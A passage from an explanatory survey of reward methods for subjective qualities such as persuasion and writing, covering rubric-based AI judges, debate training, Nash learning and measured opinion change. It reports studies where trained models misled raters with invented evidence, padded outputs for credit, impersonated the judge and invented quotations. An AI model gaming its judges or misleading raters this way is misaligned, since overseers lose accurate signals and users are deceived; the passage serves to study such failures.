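| Story questions, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

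The share of correct outputs barely changed. According to the raters' comments, the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try. Wen and colleagues had chosen the reward for programs to imitate this kind of testing. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

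*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents the misleading behaviour as a side effect of standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for story questions never received the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy received only the story's opening, and when the critics had GPT-4o check, it judged the opening insufficient to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the policy lacked the information to find the right answer and could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing.

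The critics then reran only the setting with the general reward model, one of the original three. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model that could process it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems.

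In their reply, Wen and colleagues said that the limits were deliberate. They argued that real raters rarely have time to check a long source and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had not told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention that text was missing, and they think its absence inflated the results. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

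The critics are right that the story experiments do not show what happens in well-run training, where a policy can often get more reward by being correct. Their criticism weakens the programming result less, but that result is untested. For persuasion, the flawed version may be more relevant. Someone rating a charity appeal usually can't see the charity's accounts, and a reward model trained on these ratings receives only the appeal, so it can't check the claims either.

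## Written criteria applied by AI judges

A reward model's standard of quality is stored in its parameters, where nobody can read it. To get a standard that people can read and correct, a trainer can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge then marks each output against the rubric.

### From a list to a reward

First someone, usually another language model, writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. The judge then marks each criterion 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the output earns:

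reward = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the prompt asks for an appeal for the animal shelter, and the model writes two drafts:

| Criterion | Weight | Concise draft | Padded draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what a donation pays for | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the reader how to give | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the shelter's history | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.0 |

The padded draft is three times as long and gives the wrong number of animals rehomed, but no criterion covers length or accuracy. If GRPO compares only these two drafts, it turns the gap of 0.17 into an advantage of −1 for the concise draft and +1 for the padded one, and the model learns to pad. A fourth criterion with a weight of 3, requiring every figure to be correct, would reverse the ranking. The concise draft would score 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89, and the padded one 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. But the trainer has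 to think of that criterion beforehand, and the judge needs the correct figures to apply it.

A verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

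### Rubrics for medicine, science and writing

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GRPO to train one small model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a larger model used a reference answer to write an average of 7.5 criteria, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. One medical rubric requires a particular formula and dose, so its main criteria come close to checking for a known answer.

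"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In the first, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weighted marks. In the second, which worked better, the judge read the whole list and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge's marks without criteria, the second method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

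The larger gain may be flattering, because HealthBench itself scores answers against rubrics, which doctors wrote. A further experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the effect of the criteria from that of the reference answers:

| What the judge had in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
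| Criteria written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer helped about as much as criteria did, and criteria drawn from a reference answer helped most. A short story has no reference answer, so its criteria can't be drawn from one. The importance labels made little difference. A model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them.

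A single overall mark also hides how the judge weighs one criterion against another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines cases where each of two responses meets a criterion that the other misses, so the criteria alone don't determine which is better. When judges did not reason before answering, they made up a majority rule, and even a leading reasoning model left out the trade-off it had relied on. A formula with explicit weights at least lets people see and dispute the weighting.

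*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) applied rubrics to open-ended writing, including literature and advertising. For each of 19,000 requests, a language model proposed 15 to 20 relevant qualities, merged them into five to eight, and described what writing in each score range should look like. Merging keeps overlapping criteria from counting the same quality twice. The model being trained received the rubric along with the request. A second, smaller model writes rubrics for new requests.

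On WritingBench, a test in which an AI evaluator scores responses to 1,000 writing requests, the smaller of two models rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the larger from 0.713 to 0.871. The smaller model reached only 0.766 with criteria written in a single step, so how the criteria were written mattered a good deal. Most of the smaller model's gain to 0.863 came before the rubrics served as a reward. It reached 0.816 by imitating good responses with the rubric in view, and reinforcement learning then added 0.047.

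Four experts also scored the trained models higher, and the smaller model's score rose from 0.546 to 0.708. But the experts used the same list of criteria as the AI evaluators, so their scores don't show which texts they would have preferred without one.

### Can a contested quality be written down?

A rubric is a written operational definition. *PReMISE* (2026) treats rubrics as measurement specifications because changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures. It is unclear whether words can capture a quality like good style.

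Written criteria tend to drift towards what a judge can check. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) ban vague words such as "good" and "high-quality" and call for objective checks where possible. This makes marking more consistent. But "ends on a concrete image" is easier to check than "has a moving ending", and a story can meet the first criterion without meeting the second.

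Adding up separate marks also treats the qualities as independent, but *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that in creative work they are closely linked: a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, which limits the tone, which shapes the theme. A comic letter from an abandoned dog might earn one mark for humour and another for conveying the dog's distress, even if the jokes make the distress less convincing. A trainer could add a criterion for whether the two fit together, but covering every pair among ten criteria would take 45 more. A judge that gives one overall mark can take such combinations into account, but the mark doesn't show how it did so.

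Teachers have had a similar argument about marking essays. In a keynote on assessment, Sadler contrasts analytic judging, which applies criteria fixed in advance, with holistic judging, which reaches an overall verdict first and explains it afterwards. Sadler considers the theoretical case for analytic judging weak and says the approach often leads to unsound judgements. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also identified the better document more often when they chose between two than when they marked against detailed criteria, although length accounted for much of that advantage.

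Experts may also be unable to say what they respond to. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. For example, people can recognise a face or drive through traffic but can't state the rules they follow. If literary judgement is like this, an expert's written criteria will leave out part of what the expert rewards.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' stated criteria help a language model reproduce their scores. Nine experts scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness, and later described their backgrounds and how they assign scores. The researchers edited a few of the model's parameters to make it imitate each expert, then counted how often it gave exactly the expert's score. With the expert's background alone, the model matched 29% of the scores on average. Adding the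 stated criteria lowered this to 26%. The match rate fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one.

Examples worked better than descriptions. Showing the unedited model a few proposals with an expert's scores increased the share of scores it matched for all nine experts, from an average of 16% to 27%. The model also did far better on qualities it could judge from the proposal itself. Across its edited versions, it matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness.

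These results fit the idea of tacit knowledge, but other explanations are possible. Lin and colleagues used one small model, with 8 billion parameters, which may have made poor use of long descriptions. Their editing method is one that researchers normally use to change facts. They collected the criteria after the scoring, so the experts may have been rationalising, or their standards may have changed. When experts rescored some proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, though as few as eight scores may have been compared. Most of the falls in the match were under five points, measured on about 49 test proposals per expert. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still occur about 7% of the time.

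More precise wording does not necessarily help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split rubrics into narrower criteria, which increased five AI judges' agreement with one another but not with people. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) tested rubrics that drew on specialist knowledge. Agreement between judges rose by 22% in education and 27% in academic work, which have shared standards, but fell in subjective fields.

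A rubric for persuasiveness has to list what moves people, and whoever writes it may be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues tested features of political adverts and found that almost none had a consistent effect from one election to the next. Rubrics seem better suited to stating which means of persuasion are allowed. A trainer can prohibit invented figures, for example, without having to predict anyone's reaction.

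### Credit for criteria that an output does not meet

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models then marked the same outputs against the same criteria.

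Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of those credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

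The wrong credits, 53,447 in all, fell into three types of similar size:

| Type of error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The output meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | It gives the cost of food but not of vet care, when the criterion asks for both |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | It mentions a website, and the judge assumes that readers can donate there |
| The output is only on the right topic | 29.4% | It discusses rehoming without giving the required figure |

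The stronger judge made only about a seventh as many errors, though the mix of error types was nearly the same. It also costs more to run.

### Correct marks on an incomplete list

A stronger judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. When panel members used the rubric, they preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the answers from before training on 78.4%.

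On a scale from 1 to 7, without the rubric, the trained model's answers changed by these amounts:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The padded shelter appeal has the same fault. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting, and under 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly.

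This link between the weights and the decline is a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the model on a rebalanced rubric. The judgement that quality fell comes from AI models, which may be wrong about medicine. But AI judges usually favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is fairly convincing. The same trained model continued to improve on HealthBench, which suggests that one rubric-based test can miss the same things that another leaves out.

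*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in fiction when it trained a small model to write stories against a fixed rubric. The reward climbed steadily, but the win rate against the original model's stories soon stopped improving. Training on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, led to over-optimisation. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

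Their remedy was to add a new criterion every 100 steps, giving it half the total weight, and to have the judge compare drafts in pairs instead of marking each alone. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. An AI evaluator's verdicts on versions with and without each change suggest that the comparisons did most of the work:

| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
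|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate marks | 57.5% |
| Criteria added in turn, separate marks | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added in turn, comparisons | 73.9% |

On HealthBench the reverse was true, and adding criteria in turn produced most of the gain even with separate marks. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can tell fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but not whether a story's plot is clear, although it can still pick the clearer of two plots.

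### How much the choice of judge matters

The choice of judge affects the trained model even when the rubrics stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model five times on medical questions, changing only the judge. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. Training with several of the judges also made the model's answers longer. With one of them, 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training. With another, a length penalty cut the average answer length by more than half without lowering the score.

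Averaging two judges' marks did not solve the problem. One pair produced a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that its members produced separately. Liu and colleagues then gave more weight to a judge that was confident, meaning that it put most of its probability on one mark. They also dropped any output on which the judges' marks differed by more than 30% of the scale. A dropped output receives its group's average reward, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

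Dropping alone removed about 5% of outputs and raised the first pair's score from 0.307 to 0.347. With both changes, another pair reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. In science, the best version dropped about 24% of outputs, and its gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant. The medical result may also be partly due to luck. In a smaller test with the first pair, relaxing the 30% limit to 35% cut the score from 0.330 to 0.273, below the 0.314 without any dropping. If the gain came only from removing the worst disputes, the score should not be so sensitive to the limit.

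Adding AI judges cannot correct an error that they all share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five AI judges with three people who scored the same answers. On the quality of the answers, the judges agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with each other. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. On these two, the judges also agreed more with one another than with people, so a larger panel would make the score steadier but not much closer to human opinion.

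### Testing each criterion for reliability

Trainers can also drop unreliable criteria instead of disputed outputs. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, had one judge mark every output five times on each criterion. A criterion is useful for training if its marks differ between outputs but stay much the same when the judge marks one output again. Here is an invented example, showing how many times out of five the judge marked each draft as meeting a criterion:

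| Criterion | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the monthly cost | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a moving ending | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first criterion clearly separates the drafts. On the second, the judge's repeated marks for each draft disagree, and the small differences between drafts could easily be chance. The method keeps a criterion if there is a high enough probability that stable differences between outputs explain at least half the variation in the averaged marks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five markings reaches this one-half threshold when a single marking has a reliability of one sixth.

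More than 40% of the training signals on HealthBench came from criteria whose marks varied when the judge repeated the marking. Removing these unreliable criteria raised average scores across several medical and professional tests by 3.1 points for a small model and 3.7 for a larger one, compared with using every criterion. Finding and removing them added less than 3% to the training time, because the judge can do the repeated markings in parallel.

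Stable marks can still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always give its most probable verdict, its marks became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. Their method also lets a trainer protect a criterion "for normative reasons" even if its marks are unstable.

For fiction, that safeguard would remove a moving ending from the reward because the judge can't mark it consistently, even though the ending may be what readers value most in a story. The remaining reward would favour things like stated facts and correct formatting.

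### When the disputed cases are the point

Dropping disputed outputs, like filtering out pairs that human raters dispute, suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. Liu and colleagues warn that even in medicine it could remove cases in which only one judge noticed a danger. When the quality itself is contested, it removes the examples that show how judgments of it differ.

The policy would then learn only from the drafts that the judges agreed on. A story that half the judges loved would earn no more reward than an average one, so the training would favour safe writing. AI judges may also disagree about different texts than readers do, in which case the rule would remove some texts that most people like and keep others that divide them.

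*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from several roles to bring in different standards from the start. For the shelter appeal, the roles might include a regular donor, a vet and a novelist. The list is then less likely to omit something one group cares about. But the method still combines the criteria into a single score, so how much each view counts depends on the trainer's weights.

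## Turning judgement into a contest with a winner

A trainer can make two texts or two speakers compete and reward the winner, instead of asking a judge how good one text is. The policy might write two appeals for the animal shelter, and the one the judge prefers would get a reward of 1 and the other 0. Or two copies of the policy might argue over whether the shelter deserves a council grant, and the side that convinces the judge would get the reward.

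A contest gives a subjective quality some of the features that make chess easy to score. It ends at a set point, such as after three speeches each, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The policy can also practise against itself, as AlphaZero did, so its opponent improves as it does. But a policy playing an exact copy of itself wins half the time however good it becomes, so the trainer has to test it against older versions to see any progress.

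But the result still depends on who judges, and a player can still win by influencing the judge.

### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It is a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. At the end, a human judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the model answers questions without a debate.

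The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both sides do best by telling the truth convincingly, because an opponent would expose a lie.

In some cases this works almost mechanically. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The debater must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge can test.

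Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debates like this can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes finding the best move in board games of limited length. But the honest debater might need an impractical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent who has far more.

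Both results assume that the judge gets the last small step right. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they wanted to, or lose track of a long argument. Their only formal experiment avoided the problem by using a program as the judge. Two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed six of its pixels to the judge. The judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels, but neither player could lie about a pixel.

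The question of whether a story has a moving ending can't be broken down into smaller questions with agreed answers. The argument for honesty therefore applies to the facts in a charity appeal, such as the number of animals rehomed, but not to its style.

### Winning more often and judging better

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines the two measures used in debate experiments. A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks its answer. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer when two copies of the same debater argue. A trainer can reward wins without knowing any correct answers, but needs those answers to check whether the judge has become more accurate.

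In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and software checked the quotations against the story. In a comparison called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

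| What the judge had | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. AI judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as advisers did, because the selection helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. The checked quotations were essential, since without them a debater could have invented a story that fitted its answer.

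In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained a small model on similar questions, rewarding it according to the judge's confidence in its side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, but judge accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. Training an adviser made the judge side with it about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

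Refutation, which the original proposal depends on, seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading speeches by two advisers who had not seen each other's arguments, and 68% with one adviser. Most of the gain over a single adviser therefore came from seeing a case for each answer. The trained debater also quoted nearly twice as much of the story as it had before training, which gave the judge more evidence.

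### Debate in reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. One copy solved a problem and another criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If r is the share of votes for the solver, the rewards were

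solver's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and eventually did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

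The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. It still learned to quibble about the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead to such exploitation unless the trainer restricts the players.

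A solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues describe another project in which the solver became more accurate although the critic had learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Judge accuracy is therefore not enough to show whether the training worked, and the trainer also has to test the answers the model gives without a debate.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming questions without a critic, selecting solutions this way raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting better critiques made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. The Arcadia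 experiments covered only 28 questions and may have applied too little selection pressure for a trained critic to matter.

Debate also seems to need a critic that knows more than the judge. Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

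People may gain more from debates than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. With about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance.

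### A contest against every possible rival

Two texts can also compete without anyone arguing for them. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two texts and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its most difficult rival π′:

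π* = the policy π that maximises the lowest value, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

Since one policy's chance of winning is 1 minus the other's, this is a constant-sum game. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any rival.

This works even when preferences run in a circle, as they did for the three equal groups of readers who ranked texts A, B and C differently. Each row shows how often a text wins:

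| Text | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A policy that always writes A loses to C two thirds of the time, and a policy that always writes B or always writes C can be beaten just as often. But if a policy writes each text a third of the time, no rival can beat it more than half the time, so the equal mix is the solution.

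The mix also changes only gradually when the readers change. Suppose the readers who rank the texts in the order A, B, C grow from a third to 36% of the total, and the other two groups shrink to 32% each. Text A now has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so a policy that only maximises that score always writes A, although 64% of readers prefer C to it. The Nash solution is to write A and C 36% of the time each and B 28%.

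The policy writes one text and a rival writes another. In one version, the rival is a blend of the current policy and the initial policy. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the policy's text beats the rival's. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players and reports better results than earlier methods on instruction-following and reasoning.

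Nash learning still does not account for how strongly people prefer one output to another. Of the two story endings, it would always select the one that a majority only slightly preferred.

### Contests between pieces of writing

Trainers have also used contests as rewards for creative writing. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed point of comparison, but a judge can say which of two stories is better.

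*Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good writing for the task. A generative reward model compared its texts in pairs. The trained model was competitive on writing benchmarks, and the paper reports strong resistance to reward hacking.

In *Writing-RL* (2025), the policy had to beat a high-quality reference text. AI judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, so the trainers always put the policy's text second. This made winning harder and removed the need to judge each pair in both orders. But if the opponent is fixed, GRPO provides no learning signal once every draft beats it. The Alibaba story model avoided this by using one of its own drafts as the opponent.

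*UniCreative* also argues that comparison reduces the exploitation of biases such as a preference for longer answers. The evidence for this is mixed, since voters often pick the longer of two answers. In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues found that a policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one.

### Winning by whatever moves the judge

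The main objection to all these methods is that they reward anything that sways the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with AI debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing that might influence how people read the rest. Each of 369 people then read one debate, with or without such changes, and named the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. Speaking order may have mattered more, since people were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

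Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than they found. But training similarly selects for rhetoric that sways the judge.

If both sides can use a trick equally well, it doesn't favor lying over honesty, but it makes the result depend less on who is right, and the policy gets rewarded for the trick. Truth may also be a weaker advantage for AI than the original proposal suggested. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than human ones. When people were unsure of the answer, AI persuaded them equally well of true and false claims, though it had no opponent to contradict it.

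Defenders of debate can reply that an opponent will point out the trick. The detective experiment didn't test this, because Liu and colleagues added the manipulation without changing the other side's speeches. Their results suggest a warning could help, because people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of people identified it.

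Another remedy is to use several judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. One likely reason is that AI judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors that were copies of one model. Mixing different models didn't make the errors independent.

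A trainer can also restrict what players may do, for example by checking their quotations and limiting their word counts, or get judges to look harder at the evidence. In the detective experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. But those who cited physical evidence may have been more careful readers to begin with.

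These remedies all rely on the question having a right answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible argument. A short story is partly meant to move the judge, so the concern becomes whether the judge resembles the readers the trainer wants to please.

The contest doesn't measure whether either appeal for the shelter is persuasive at all. Both might leave a reader's opinion unchanged, and the judge would still have to name a winner.

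## Training on measured belief change

To reward persuasion itself, a trainer has to measure how much a listener's beliefs change. Commentators disagree about whether anyone can do this at the scale training requires. Some argue that nobody can, that counts of views or shares are no substitute, and that this is why models have made little progress at persuasion while improving at so much else. Others reply that a company with many real users can already measure persuasion by what those users click on and buy. They expect simulated users to help less, because a model can learn tricks that work only on the simulation.

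### Clicks from real users

Meta used data on its users' clicks to train a new version of the language model that rewrites adverts for Facebook advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the method. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and counted the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as the winner. They fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the policy on the reward model's scores. A reward model fitted directly to click-through rates was worse at ranking similar texts.

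For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers got either the click-trained model or one trained only to imitate good adverts. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. Some of the gap may be due to the number of text variations rather than better writing. Advertisers with the click-trained model created 18.5% more variations, and Facebook tends to show people the ones that perform best, so it had more to choose from.

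The test resolves the sceptics' doubts only in part. Thousands of people may react to a single advert, which is plenty for training, but a click shows that the advert got someone's attention, not that it changed their mind. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. They also had to penalise length because the model tended to write adverts that were too long.

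### A reward model for changed minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured opinions directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a language model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more.

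The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicts from a partial conversation how far the person's opinion will move. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted opinion change.

By the earlier calculation, detecting a 2-point difference between two particular appeals takes about 4,900 readers. A reward model needs far fewer people per text because it uses all the conversations together to learn which features go with larger belief changes. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations total about 8,400 hours. At $14 an hour, that would cost roughly $120,000, which an AI company could easily afford.

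| What the researchers changed | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model chose the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model chose the replies of leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Model imitated 9,270 highly persuasive conversations | 0.26, possibly chance |
| Model or reward model had personal details about the listener | 0.43 |
| Model had an instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
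| Model had ten times the computing power in its initial training | 1.59 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped much less with models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from. Uniform replies would cause a similar problem for GRPO.

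Imitation may have failed because a conversation can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote, such as a listener who was already wavering. A reward model can also learn from conversations that went badly, which imitation training leaves out. Personal details added at most one point, whether the researchers put them in the model's instructions, the imitation data or the reward model.

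The researchers achieved these gains by using the reward model to select replies, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can push a model much further towards whatever the reward model scores highly, because selection can only pick replies the model might have written anyway. Both the gain and the damage from the reward model's errors could therefore be larger. The experiment may also understate what selection can do, because the researchers used the reward model only to compare replies written under the same instructions, never to compare a story with a list of facts.

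The reward model also learned only from opinions that people gave immediately after the conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If some arguments have longer-lasting effects than others, this reward does not score them higher for it.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, and instructing the model to rely on facts worked best. Under that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

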